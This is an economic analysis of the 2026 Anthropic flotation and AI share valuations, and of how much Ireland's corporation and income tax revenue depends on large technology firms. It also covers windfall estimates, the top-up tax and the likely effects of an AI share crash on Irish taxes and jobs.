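The amounts in 2026 were unusually large. According to Aristotle Capital, all US flotations in 2025 raised a total of $45 billion, and Anthropic alone raised twice that. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said up to three American companies could float that year at more than $1 trillion each. No company had ever done so on a US exchange. *Mega-IPOs*, a note from the European private bank Quintet, described the expected flotations of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as potentially the largest liquidity shock since the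 dotcom era, meaning that investors might have to sell many other assets to pay for the shares.

But the historical pattern is weaker than it looks. Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston argued in 2005 that much of it comes from hindsight. If companies sell more shares as prices rise and stop when prices fall, the number of new shares will look high just before every peak, even if nobody foresaw the fall. During the boom, nobody can use this to tell whether the peak has come. More companies floated in the United States in 1996 than in 1999, so the wave of flotations peaked well before share prices did.

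Baker and Wurgler also compared shares with debt, and in 2026 debt was funding most AI investment. If managers at these companies were sure their shares were overpriced, they would probably sell more shares and borrow less. They may think lenders are being even more generous than shareholders, which would also be a reason for concern.

Anthropic's flotation is hard to read as a sign of mania. Existing shareholders supplied only about 2% of the shares on offer, although lock-ups and the wish to make a good impression would explain some of that restraint. The first-day gain of 17% was also close to normal. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, calculates that American flotations since 1980 have gained a little under 20% on average on their first day, and that the average in 1999 was around 70%. But most flotations are far smaller, and Anthropic would have raised almost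 $16 billion more if it had sold its shares at the first day's closing price.

The market also absorbed the shares without obvious difficulty. Barclays had argued that today's share market is deeper than in previous cycles and has more sources of capital, though it conceded that share buybacks might offset less of the new supply than before. Barclays helped to run Anthropic's flotation, so it had a reason to be optimistic. But Anthropic sold its shares above the target range, two weeks after AI shares had plunged, and the price then rose. Some investors may have sold other shares to buy Anthropic, helping to push the indexes to their seven-month lows, but the indexes had already been falling for weeks, and one day's prices are not enough to separate the causes.

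The flotation adds little to the case that AI shares are too expensive. It shows that investors will pay a high price for an AI company, but Nvidia's share price already showed that. How many shares insiders sell once they are allowed to will be better evidence.

### What the listing reveals, and what it replaces

There is also an argument that flotations make the financial system safer. A listed company has to publish results every quarter and describe its main risks, while a private one can keep its accounts to itself. The ECB complains that circular deals make it hard to judge the real demand for AI, so better information about one of the largest buyers of computing power should help.

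Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an article for his AI newsletter. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion. The filing also reported a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz explained that this came from Anthropic's rising value, because the company had issued notes that convert into shares and had to record the increase in their value as a cost. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. At the offer price, Anthropic was valued at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

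The most important figure for financial stability is the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. With the proceeds of the flotation and the private sale, plus the cash it already had, Anthropic has about $250 billion, less than a third of that amount. The rest has to come from customers or more fundraising. This need for money helps explain why a company with $131 billion in the bank would sell shares, though it may also have thought the price was attractive.

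Anthropic received $118 billion in November by selling shares, and it doesn't have to pay its new shareholders anything. If it had borrowed the money at 6% interest, it would owe about $7 billion a year whether or not its models sold. The Central Bank of Ireland worries more about debt than about shares, so the flotation slightly reduced the risk that the bank put at the top of its list on the same day.

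The reduction is slight because $118 billion is only about 3% of the off-balance-sheet commitments that the ECB counted at Anthropic and seven other companies. A company with more shareholders' money can also borrow more easily, so the new shares may eventually support extra debt.

Chip and cloud companies provided $26 billion, more than a fifth of the money Anthropic received, which is the kind of circular financing that worries the ECB. The filing and the flotation only make such deals easier to see. But listing also gives Anthropic a daily market price. While it was private, its official value changed only when it raised money, so Google and other companies that own stakes in it could go months without having to acknowledge a fall in its value.

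### Anthropic's own presence in Ireland

Anthropic is a Delaware company based in San Francisco. It has an office in Dublin and an Irish subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland Limited, which contracts with customers in much of Europe. In 2025 it announced about 100 new jobs in Europe, including some in Dublin and London. Even if all of them had been in Dublin, Anthropic would have remained a small employer by the standards of the Irish technology industry, in which Apple, Microsoft and Google each employ thousands of people.

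Anthropic's tax payments are unlikely to matter much to the Irish state yet either. The company has only recently begun to earn profits. Mowshowitz cites an operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which implies less than $2 billion of profit worldwide, before the adjustments that companies often leave out of such figures. Ireland could tax only the part that Anthropic records there. This could change quickly if the company keeps growing and runs more of its foreign business through Dublin, as older technology companies did.

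For now, a collapse in Anthropic's share price would do Ireland little direct harm. The indirect harm could be greater, because Google and Microsoft, two of the companies that bought Anthropic's shares in November, have large Irish operations. If Anthropic could not keep its promises to buy computing power, Google would lose revenue as well as part of its investment, and Ireland taxes some of Google's profits.

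## How much of Ireland's tax revenue comes from large technology companies?

Corporation tax supplied almost a third of all Irish tax in 2025, according to official figures. Two technology groups, widely believed to be Apple and Microsoft, probably paid around 40% of corporation tax, or roughly one euro in every eight that the state collects in tax. The 40% figure is for 2024 and is an estimate because the tax authority keeps each company's payments confidential.

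*Corporation Tax* (2026), the annual report by Ireland's tax authority, Revenue, puts corporation tax receipts for 2025 at €32.9 billion, 17% more than in 2024. This figure excludes €1.7 billion of back tax from Apple, which lost a case at the EU's highest court in September 2024. The Department of Finance also excludes it in *Tax revenues robust in 2025 and sustained investment in public services*. If the Apple money were included in both years, receipts would appear to have fallen in 2025, because most of it arrived in 2024.

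### A few very large payers

Nearly 85,000 companies paid corporation tax in 2025, but 267 of them paid €27 billion of the €32.9 billion collected. The ten companies that paid the most contributed €18.6 billion, or 56% of the total. Their employees also paid over €1 billion in income tax.

The ten companies that paid the most in 2022 paid €2 billion less in 2023, but total receipts still rose because other companies paid more.

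Revenue does not publish a figure for the three largest groups. Cronin (2026), an economist at the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the independent body that monitors the state's budgets, estimates in *More concentration, more risk* that they paid 46% of receipts in 2024, or about €13 billion, up from around a third between 2017 and 2021. Two technology groups paid almost €11 billion of this, and a pharmaceutical group paid the rest.

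Cronin does not name the three firms. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland exposed as 46% of corporation tax comes from three firms* said they were "understood" to be Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly, while The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) stated it as fact in the headline. The names are very plausible, but the amounts are rough. American groups publish their worldwide sales and profits, which show that Apple and Microsoft both grew by more than 10% in 2025. Those accounts have not usually shown how much tax the Irish subsidiaries paid, and Cronin calls the estimates "much cruder than we would like". Better evidence should follow, because new EU and US rules require large groups to publish more of their tax payments by country.

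Technology's share is smaller in Revenue's breakdown by industry. Information and communications companies paid €7 billion in 2025 and computer manufacturers paid €2.6 billion, together 29% of the total. Chemical and pharmaceutical manufacturers paid €7.3 billion, or 22%.

The 29% figure is almost certainly too low. In 2024 the same two technology categories paid €10.5 billion, which is less than Cronin's estimate for just two groups, and Google, Meta and many others also paid tax that year. Cronin's estimate may be somewhat high, but technology groups probably also pay a lot of tax through subsidiaries that Revenue classes under other industries. For example, a subsidiary that resells phones might be classed under wholesale.

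Tax revenue from pharmaceutical companies is catching up with revenue from technology companies. Tax from chemical and drug manufacturers rose by €3.2 billion, or about 80%, in 2025, while tax from computer manufacturers fell by €1.7 billion. Cronin attributes part of the pharmaceutical growth to weight-loss and diabetes medicines, whose active ingredient Ireland appears to produce in large quantities. He attributes another part to a company that rushed exports to the United States before expected tariffs.

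### Why Ireland taxes so much profit

Companies in Ireland reported trading profits of €339 billion in 2024, more than the country's national income on the measure that Irish economists prefer. Most of that money came from customers abroad. When an American company puts its European headquarters in Dublin or Cork, the Irish subsidiary often signs the contracts with customers in Germany or Spain and records the sales. Ireland's 12.5% tax rate on trading profits, EU membership and English-speaking workforce made this attractive.

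A headquarters did not always bring in much tax, though. Many Irish subsidiaries did not own the software or patents behind the products they sold. They paid royalties for them to a related company in a place such as Bermuda, so most of the profit left Ireland before Ireland could tax it.

In the mid-2010s the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, persuaded governments to tie taxable profits more closely to the places where companies have real staff and operations. Ireland closed the Bermuda arrangement to new users in 2015 and to existing ones at the end of 2020. Companies then needed somewhere else to hold their intellectual property, such as patents, software and brands. Many chose an Irish subsidiary that already employed a lot of people.

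The subsidiary typically bought the intellectual property from another part of the same group. Ireland lets a company deduct the price from its profits over several years, much as it would deduct the cost of a machine. For purchases since October 2017, these deductions and the interest on money borrowed for the purchase cannot together exceed 80% of the income from the business that uses the intellectual property.

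A hypothetical subsidiary earns €10 billion a year and pays €90 billion for patents, which it writes off over ten years. It could deduct €9 billion a year, but the cap limits it to €8 billion. Each year it pays 12.5% tax on the remaining €2 billion, or €250 million, and carries the unused €1 billion forward. After ten years it has €10 billion of unused deductions, enough for one more full year and part of another. It then pays tax on the whole €10 billion, so its annual bill rises fivefold to €1.25 billion without any increase in sales.

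Revenue's figures suggest that something like this has been happening. Companies used about €70 billion of the €131 billion in intellectual property deductions available to them in 2021, but only about €40 billion in 2024. At a rate of 12.5%, a €30 billion fall in deductions adds €3.75 billion to the annual tax bill. This is a little under a third of the growth in corporation tax between those years, so higher profits probably mattered more.

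In April 2023, the Department of Finance forecast that corporation tax receipts would reach €27 billion in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporation tax receipts projected to hit €27 billion by 2026* (2023). It expected companies to move more assets to Ireland and use up more of their deductions. Receipts passed €27 billion in 2024, two years earlier than forecast.

Not all the deductions are running out. The unused amount that companies carried forward grew from €61 billion in 2021 to €111 billion in 2024. At a tax rate of 12.5%, that could cut future tax bills by almost €14 billion. The saving would take years, because a company can use the deductions only against income from the same business, often subject to the cap. Some companies may never earn enough to use them all. But the state can't assume that every large claimant will soon pay tax on its full profits.

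### The top-up tax and the receipts of 2026

Since 2024, groups with worldwide revenue above €750 million have owed tax at an effective rate of at least 15%. Ireland kept its 12.5% rate and added a top-up tax to cover the difference. A company that pays €125 million at the 12.5% rate on €1 billion of profit owes another €25 million. If tax credits had cut the initial €125 million to €100 million, it would owe another €50 million.

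The first payments fell due in June 2026. In July, multinationals paid an extra €1 billion as the new rate took effect, according to The Irish Times' *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July* (2026).

A year earlier, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council had expected the top-up tax to add €3 billion to receipts in 2026 and a further €2 billion in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Fiscal council predicts another surge in corporation tax* (2025). Those figures look reasonable, because raising the tax rate from 12.5% to 15% increases a tax bill by a fifth, and a fifth of the €28.4 billion that large companies paid in 2025 is €5.7 billion, though not all of them are big enough for the new rules to apply.

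Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister and finance minister, also expects the top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 but €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Payment dates may explain some of the higher 2027 figure. Groups have 18 months to pay after the end of their first year under the rules, and 15 months after each later year. Apple's financial year ends in September, so its first two deadlines should fall in March and December 2027, which would put two years of top-up tax into one calendar year.

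The timing of payments also made the tax figures for autumn 2026 hard to interpret. On 19 September, The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026) reported that the Department of Finance expected corporation tax for the year to beat its €35.3 billion projection by "a wide margin". Companies then paid €4.9 billion in September, up from €1.8 billion a year earlier. McNally's *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early* (2026) reported that much of the increase was tax multinationals had paid early, and that the department had lowered its near-term forecast. By 4 October, the department expected receipts to rise in 2026 but to miss even its recent forecasts, according to The Irish Times' *Budget day looms amid first hints of uncertainty over corporation tax* (2026).

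Corporation tax brought in a record €10.8 billion in November, which is always its biggest month. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) linked the result to the top-up tax and to better-than-expected earnings in the technology sector. The total was 8% higher than in November 2025, a modest rise given that there was no top-up tax then, but some companies had already paid in September. September and November together produced €15.7 billion, a third more than in the same months of 2025 and almost half of the tax's total for that year.

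The monthly figures are weak evidence about any one industry. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton noted in its *Exchequer returns commentary* (2025) that the department gives no breakdown by sector. The firm could say only that technology had "likely" driven the jump in November 2025. Companies whose financial year ends in December pay their second instalment in November. Google and Meta have December year-ends, but Apple's year ends in September and Microsoft's in June. If the Irish subsidiaries follow their parents' calendars, a record November probably owes more to Google, Meta and the drug companies than to Apple and Microsoft, the two largest taxpayers.

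Other taxes have grown too. The state collected €85 billion of tax in the first ten months of 2026, a record for that period, according to The Irish Times' *Record €85bn tax take as Government spending continues to climb* (2026).

### How much of it is a windfall?

Irish officials use the term "windfall" for corporation tax revenue that activity in the Irish economy can't explain. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Pre Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) lists €18.4 billion of "potentially transitory" corporation tax for 2025 and €20 billion for 2026.

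Any estimate of the windfall depends on an assumption about how much corporation tax would be normal. Subtracting the estimated €18.4 billion windfall from the 2025 receipts leaves €14.5 billion, or 4.3% of Ireland's modified national income. Doing the same with the department's €35.3 billion projection for 2026 also leaves 4.3%, so the estimates seem to treat normal corporation tax as a roughly constant share of the economy. Assuming a normal share of 5% instead would reduce the 2025 windfall to about €16 billion.

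Published estimates also differ because they were made at different times. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report November 2025* (2025) put the windfall at €17.6 billion for 2025 and €18.7 billion for 2026. Nine months later, the estimates for both years were higher. The report's figure for 2024, €28.6 billion, includes money from the Apple ruling, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for later years. The council's reports use the Department of Finance's windfall estimates, so they do not independently confirm the department's figures.

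A windfall in this sense need not be temporary, since a company that makes a successful drug in Ireland may pay tax there for decades. The top-up tax will probably also increase the official windfall, because it raises receipts without adding activity to the Irish economy.

Modified national income, or GNI*, is the usual yardstick because gross domestic product (GDP) exaggerates the size of the Irish economy. GDP counts everything that companies produce in Ireland, including profits that belong to foreign shareholders. When multinationals moved intellectual property to Ireland in 2015, GDP grew by about a quarter, although Irish people were not nearly that much better off. GNI* leaves out foreign owners' profits and the depreciation of intellectual property and leased aircraft, which inflates other measures of Irish income.

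The choice between GDP and GNI* affects how risky the public finances look. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Supporting items Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) notes that Ireland's debt looks low as a share of GDP, and that EU budget rules rely heavily on GDP. State revenue was 42.6% of national income (GNI*) in 2025, or 37.2% without the windfall, according to the Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026). GNI* still includes the corporation tax that multinationals pay, because that money stays in Ireland and counts as Irish income.

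Without the windfall, the government would have a deficit of €11 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland's economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (2026), which used the department's estimates. That matches the council's August projection of a €9 billion surplus for 2026 once €20 billion of windfall tax is subtracted.

### Phones, software and AI

The companies behind this revenue have very different stakes in the AI boom.

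| Company | Main source of profit | Role in the AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhones, other devices and services sold to their owners | Adds AI to its products, but spends far less on data centres than the big cloud companies |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud computing | Sells AI services and builds data centres |
| Google | Advertising, with a growing cloud business | Develops AI models, designs chips and builds data centres |
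| Meta | Advertising | Develops AI models and builds data centres |
| Eli Lilly | Medicines | Mainly a user of AI |

Of the three companies reported in the press as Ireland's largest taxpayers, only Microsoft both sells AI on a large scale and builds the infrastructure for it. Nvidia, whose business depends more directly on AI, is not among the three.

No published figure divides the €11 billion between Apple and Microsoft. If they had paid equal amounts, Microsoft would have paid about a fifth of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024, or around 6% of all tax. Only part of that would have come from AI, because Microsoft was already very profitable from Windows, Office and ordinary cloud computing. But AI is hard to separate from the rest of its business, because Microsoft also sells it as part of other products, such as Office subscriptions that cost more with an AI assistant included.

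Google and Meta are harder to classify. They earn most of their money from advertising and spend a lot of it on building data centres. They also use AI to choose which advertisements to show, so some of their AI spending already supports the profits that Ireland taxes. The return on the spending is still uncertain, so Cronin thinks the range of possible outcomes for technology profits is very wide.

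## Would a fall in AI shares cut the tax Ireland collects?

Companies pay corporation tax on their profits, so a lower share price does not by itself cost the Irish state money. Irish corporation tax receipts reached a record in November 2026, even though chip shares fell by more than 10% that month, because companies were paying tax on profits they had already made.

A fall could still cost the state money if profits dropped too, or if companies moved their profits out of Ireland. Among taxpayers, technology workers who receive part of their pay in shares would be affected almost immediately.

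### A company whose shares halve

A hypothetical company with €40 billion of taxable profit in Ireland would pay 15% of it, or €6 billion, in tax. If its share price halved but its profit stayed the same, it would still pay €6 billion. If its profit fell by a quarter, to €30 billion, it would pay €4.5 billion, and the state would collect €1.5 billion less.

Most of this loss would show up quickly. Ordinary corporation tax, at 12.5%, accounts for €1.25 billion of it, and large companies have to pay 90% of that tax before their financial year ends, based on the profit they expect for the year. The other €250 million is top-up tax, which the company pays more than a year later.

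The company is invented, but its size is realistic. According to The Currency's *Budget 2027 and the best laid plans* (2026), Microsoft reported €654 million of top-up tax due in 2026, and Apple owes €1.2 billion, due early in 2027. At the normal top-up rate of 2.5% of profit, these bills suggest Irish profits of roughly €26 billion at Microsoft and €48 billion at Apple, though tax credits and allowances make the estimates imprecise. At 15%, Microsoft would pay almost €4 billion a year and Apple a little over €7 billion.

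On those figures, losing a quarter of Microsoft's Irish profit would cost the state about €1 billion a year. Losing a quarter of Apple's would cost €1.8 billion, but Apple depends less on AI. People will still buy iPhones after an AI crash, although they may keep their old ones for longer if the crash causes a recession.

### Fewer customers for computing

Profit usually falls faster than sales. A company with €100 billion of sales and €60 billion of costs makes a profit of €40 billion. If its sales drop by 10% and it can't cut its costs, its profit drops by 25%, to €30 billion.

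Ireland could bear more than its share of such a drop. In many multinational groups, the subsidiaries that sell in countries like Germany or Spain earn a small, steady margin, and the subsidiary that owns the software or patents, which is often Irish, keeps the remaining profit. This lets Ireland tax huge profits in good years, but it also means that most of the shortfall in a bad year comes out of the profit Ireland taxes.

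The first customers to cut back, though, would probably be AI companies that depend on investors' money, and most of the big ones are American. If one of them cancelled a contract with Microsoft or Google, most of the lost revenue would probably have gone to the American parent, because the Irish subsidiaries mainly serve customers outside the Americas. Ireland would lose more if European businesses stopped paying for cloud services and AI subscriptions. A slump in chip sales would matter less, since Nvidia is not one of Ireland's three largest taxpayers.

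Companies can also respond to a crash by spending less, which raises their taxable profit. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. It then cut costs, and its profit rose by more than two thirds in 2023.

### Write-downs, depreciation and interest

Ireland generally lets a company deduct the cost of machinery in equal parts over eight years. A subsidiary that buys €8 billion of servers deducts €1 billion a year, which cuts its tax by €125 million a year at the 12.5% rate. It gets this deduction whether AI shares rise or fall.

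If AI disappoints and the servers lose half their value, the company writes them down in its accounts. For ordinary corporation tax, it still deducts €1 billion a year unless it sells or scraps the servers. The top-up tax would fall sooner because its calculation starts from accounting profit, which the write-down reduces.

A write-down of intellectual property, however, can immediately increase a company's Irish tax deductions, because deductions for patents and software follow the company's accounts unless it has chosen a fixed 15-year schedule. Suppose a subsidiary earns €10 billion a year from software and deducts €4 billion of the software's purchase price. It pays 12.5% on the remaining €6 billion, or €750 million. If a cheap AI rival then makes the software less valuable and the subsidiary writes off another €10 billion, its deductions rise to €14 billion. They are capped at 80% of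 the software income, so it uses €8 billion this year, which cuts its ordinary tax to €250 million, and carries the other €6 billion forward.

This is probably the most direct link between valuations and Irish corporation tax. It doesn't depend directly on the share price, because accountants compare the book value of the software with the income they expect from it. But the same bad news could lower both the share price and the expected income. The cap would reduce the first year's loss and spread the rest over later years.

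A company deducts the cost of equipment in the country where the subsidiary that owns it pays tax. Many of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, where companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year, so these deductions mainly reduce American tax. But some of the equipment is in Ireland, where data centres accounted for 13% of all imports, according to The Irish Times' *Targeted supports more critical amid a gradual economic slowdown* (2026).

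Equipment abroad can also reduce Irish profits when companies in the same group charge each other for it. An Irish subsidiary that sells cloud services from servers in another country has to pay the servers' owner. If the subsidiary holds rights to the group's software, it may also pay part of the development cost, including the cost of the computers that train AI models. Because of these charges, AI spending could affect Irish tax more than the location of the data centres suggests, but groups do not usually publish enough detail to show how much of the spending is charged to Ireland.

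Losses on stakes in AI companies would affect Irish tax less. If Microsoft's stake in OpenAI lost value, Microsoft's reported profit could fall sharply. But Ireland treats a loss on an investment in shares as a capital loss, which a company can't deduct from its trading profit, and the American parent probably holds the stake anyway.

Higher borrowing costs would have a small direct effect on the tax Ireland collects. If an Irish subsidiary paid one percentage point more on €10 billion of debt, it would deduct another €100 million of interest and pay about €12.5 million less in ordinary corporation tax. The state would lose more if high interest rates stopped construction, because builders and electricians would earn less and pay less income tax. The Central Bank of Ireland has expected multinationals' investment to provide a significant part of the growth in domestic demand. In September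 the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), a Dublin research body, forecast that AI investment into Ireland was likely to continue in the near term (Brennan, 2026, *We need to be 'weaning ourselves off' corporation tax windfall*).

### Could the profits leave Ireland?

Ireland would lose a large amount of corporation tax fastest if a company moved its intellectual property elsewhere. NERI's *Budget 2026*, a commentary from a research institute that trade unions support, argued that multinationals can easily change their tax arrangements. It listed three dangers: a change in US policy, a downturn at one company, and a board's decision to move assets.

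The Currency disagrees, at least about how easy this has become. The companies that stayed in Ireland have added staff, drug factories and data centres, so a smaller share of their profit now depends on tax planning alone. The taxable profits of foreign-owned multinationals doubled in three years to €245 billion in 2024. The article acknowledges that neither its author nor government officials know how much of the revenue is still at risk. ESRI's *Ireland's medium-term economic outlook* notes that windfall taxes could by definition disappear rapidly, but that does not show how likely they are to do so.

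The Currency's argument is stronger for factories than for software. The patents and code behind a cloud service can be transferred by contract, so they are easier to move than a drug factory in Cork. Moving them to the United States is especially easy because cloud companies already employ many of their engineers there. Since 2026 the US has taxed some of the income that American companies earn from foreign customers at about 14%, slightly below the 15% they pay in Ireland.

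A fall in share prices does little to change this choice. It could affect the timing, because Ireland charges 12.5% tax on the gain in value when a company moves such assets abroad. A crash would shrink that gain, so a company that already wanted to leave could do so with a smaller tax bill. But it would also have to pay for the move and might give up unused Irish deductions, so US tax policy seems much more likely to cause departures than a bad year on the stock market.

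### Workers who receive shares

Many technology companies promise staff a number of shares and hand them over in stages. Ireland treats the shares as pay on the day the employee becomes entitled to them, and taxes them at that day's price.

A hypothetical engineer in Dublin earns €100,000 in cash and receives shares worth €60,000 each year. At this income, the 2026 rates are 40% for income tax, 8% for the universal social charge (a second tax on income) and, since October, 4.35% for social insurance.

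| | Shares worth €60,000 | Shares worth €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax, 40% | €24,000 | €12,000 |
| Universal social charge, 8% | €4,800 | €2,400 |
| Social insurance, 4.35% | €2,610 | €1,305 |
| Total | €31,410 | €15,705 |

If the share price halves, the state loses €15,705 a year from this engineer, even though the engineer's salary and the company's profit haven't changed. It could recover up to €4,500 of that in corporation tax if the Irish subsidiary reimburses its parent for the shares, because the subsidiary's deductible costs would fall by €30,000.

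The loss would also shrink over time if the engineer kept the job. Companies often set the value of new awards in money and convert it into shares at the current price, so an award made after a crash contains more shares.

The technology sector employs just over 6% of Ireland's workers but provides 17% of its income tax, according to Reuters' *Ireland highly exposed to AI-related U.S. equity price correction, finance ministry says*. Income tax raises more than €35 billion a year, so the sector's share is about €6 billion. If a fifth of that came from share awards, which is only an assumption, a halving of share prices would cost the state about €600 million a year. That is less than it would lose if Microsoft's Irish profit fell by a quarter. Layoffs would cost more per person, because the state would also lose the tax on salaries.

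A crash would also reduce revenue from capital gains tax, which people pay when they sell shares at a profit. This tax supplies only around 2% of Irish tax, and much of what it raises comes from property and private businesses.

### What happened in 2001 and 2022

US technology shares fell steeply in 2000–2002 and again in 2022. Official receipts show that Irish corporation tax rose through both falls.

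| Year | Nasdaq Composite | Corporation tax | Income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −39% | €3.9bn | €9.1bn |
| 2001 | −21% | €4.1bn | €9.3bn |
| 2002 | −32% | €4.8bn | €9.1bn |
| 2003 | +50% | €5.2bn | €9.2bn |
| 2021 | +21% | €15.3bn | €26.7bn |
| 2022 | −33% | €22.6bn | €30.7bn |
| 2023 | +43% | €23.8bn | €32.9bn |

The rise in the early 2000s is less reassuring because the state began moving payment dates forward in 2002, so companies paid some of their tax earlier than under the old rules. The state also cut the standard corporation tax rate from 24% in 2000 to 12.5% in 2003, which would have reduced receipts, although many multinationals already paid a special 10% rate. Income tax barely grew, but the government had also cut income tax rates, so the totals can't show how much the state lost on share options.

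The crash hurt the profits of some companies with large Irish operations. Intel, which had a big plant in County Kildare, saw its worldwide profit fall by almost 90% in 2001. Ireland still collected more corporation tax that year. Its economy was growing, and the state did not depend on Intel as heavily as it now depends on Apple and Microsoft.

In 2022, Ireland's corporation tax receipts rose by 48% while the Nasdaq lost a third of its value. Profits explain much of the difference. Apple's profit grew by about 5% in its 2022 financial year and Microsoft's by about 19%, although both companies' shares fell by more than a quarter over the calendar year. Total receipts grew even though profit fell by about a fifth at Alphabet, Google's parent, and by about two fifths at Meta, which both have large Irish operations.

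Corporation tax fell below its 2022 level in each month from August to October 2023, although it grew by 5% over the whole year. Some of the weakness may have been a delayed effect of the technology slump, but pharmaceutical exports were also falling from their pandemic highs.

Income tax receipts grew by 15% in 2022 and 7% in 2023. Employment and wages were rising after the pandemic, which would have hidden any fall in tax from share awards.

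The 2022 fall in share prices began mainly because interest rates rose. Investors paid less for each euro of profit, but businesses kept buying software and cloud services. If AI shares fall because AI spending doesn't pay off, profits will suffer from the start. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also have far more equipment to pay for now. They invested about $150 billion in 2022 and several times as much in 2026, and the cost of those servers will keep reducing their profits for years, even if customers leave.

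The dotcom crash is a closer match, because it too followed heavy investment in equipment, but Ireland taxed a very different set of companies then. The property crash better shows how fast corporation tax can fall when the main taxpayers' profits collapse. Receipts fell almost 40%, from €6.4 billion in 2007 to €3.9 billion in 2009.

### Official estimates of the damage

In July 2026 the Department of Finance published research on a fall in US shares. The Department expected damage through several channels, including "lower multinational investment and employment, and weaker external demand", as quoted by The Currency. In the central scenario, US share prices fall by about 10% and recover gradually. Within a year, Ireland's modified domestic demand, which measures spending within Ireland without some of the distortions multinationals cause, is 1.6% lower than it would otherwise have been.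 Reuters reports that investment falls by 4.5%, exports by 2.6% and household spending by 0.7%. If shares fall by 20%, domestic demand is about 3.25% lower.

The department called the possible damage to the public finances "significant", but Reuters reports no figure in euros. Taxes other than corporation tax raise a little over €70 billion a year. A rough estimate is that if they fell in line with domestic demand, the state would lose €1.2 billion in the central scenario and €2.3 billion in the severe one. The loss could be higher because well-paid technology workers pay a large share of income tax.

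Both scenarios are mild compared with past crashes. The S&P 500 fell by about 25% from its peak in 2022 and by almost half between 2000 and 2002. In these estimates, doubling the fall in share prices roughly doubles the damage, but that may not hold if a large AI borrower defaults and lenders panic. Other events can also easily outweigh an effect of this size. Irish domestic demand grew by 8.4% in 2022, according to the IMF's *Ireland 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). That doesn't refute the department, because the economy was recovering from the pandemic and might have grown even faster if shares hadn't fallen. The Irish Times' *How bad would an AI crash really be for Ireland?* (2026) called the exercise "limited but useful", which seems fair.

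Technology provides just over 20% of corporation tax, according to the same research. Like Revenue's figure for information and communications companies, that figure probably leaves out computer manufacturers and perhaps Apple, so it would understate the tax lost in a technology slump.

In a harsher case, technology groups pay half of all corporation tax, or about €16 billion, and their Irish profits fall by a quarter. The state would then lose €4 billion a year. Adding the €2.3 billion from the severe scenario brings the loss to a little over €6 billion, about 6% of all tax. That would be serious, but technology companies would still pay around €12 billion in corporation tax.

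Other official estimates of the loss are much larger, though they are not based on share prices. In December 2025, the Department of Finance estimated that if corporation tax receipts fell back to their 2020 level of €11.8 billion, the state would immediately run a deficit, which would grow to nearly €30 billion by 2030, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Large Deficit if Corporate Tax Receipts Shrink* (2025).

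That would mean losing about €21 billion a year compared with 2025, probably far more than the three largest taxpayers pay together. The department described its scenario as a worst case, and a fall in AI shares seems unlikely to cause it unless many companies also relocated or tax rules changed significantly.

The deficit of nearly €30 billion is plausible if the revenue disappears. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council projects a surplus of €5.6 billion in 2030, when it expects that €26.7 billion of corporation tax could be temporary. Without that money, the surplus would become a deficit of about €21 billion. The department's scenario is harsher because it holds corporation tax at its 2020 level while the economy and public spending keep growing.

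The IMF takes a similar view of Ireland's current public finances. After removing its own estimate of excess corporation tax and adjusting for the economic cycle, it projects a deficit before interest payments of 1.8% of GDP in 2026, or around €12 billion. This figure measures how much the state relies on the excess tax, and it does not depend on the price of AI shares.

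## What would happen to Irish jobs if AI disappoints, or if it succeeds?

About 175,000 people work in Ireland's technology sector. Large job cuts there would add fairly little to national unemployment, but the state would lose more tax revenue than it would from the same number of cuts in most other industries.

In May 2026 the Central Bank of Ireland warned that AI could do harm by disappointing or by succeeding too quickly, as The Journal's *Risk to Irish economy from the Middle East war* reported. Some technology companies could be exposed to both risks. Microsoft, for example, builds AI and also sells software that AI might displace.

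### How many jobs, and how well paid

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Annual Employment Survey 2025* covers companies that the state's enterprise agencies support. Foreign-owned companies in information, communication and computer services had 109,300 permanent full-time jobs in 2025, a little under 4% of all Irish employment. About 40,500 of these were in computer programming. Foreign-owned makers of computers, electronics and optical products, which the survey counts as manufacturers, had another 20,900. Irish-owned companies in information, communication and computer services had 26,400.

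The sector accounts for 17% of income tax, about €6 billion a year, or €34,000 per worker. A single employee would have to earn around €105,000 to owe that much. Average pay is probably lower, because Ireland taxes high earners at higher rates, so a few very well-paid people raise the average tax bill proportionally more than the average wage. The total also includes the tax employees pay on shares from their employer.

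### How the money reaches other workers

IDA Ireland is the state agency that attracts foreign companies. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its client companies employ 312,468 people, around 11% of the national total, in industries ranging from software to medicines. In 2024 they spent €25.4 billion on payroll, €11.6 billion on Irish services and €3.8 billion on Irish materials. That works out at roughly €82,500 in pay and €50,000 in purchases from Irish suppliers per job.

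This spending supports caterers, cleaners, lawyers and builders. IDA Ireland has used a rule of thumb that ten jobs at its clients support another eight elsewhere. The agency exists to attract multinationals, so it has reason to favour a high estimate, and some suppliers would find new customers if a multinational left. But counting only the direct jobs would clearly understate the effect.

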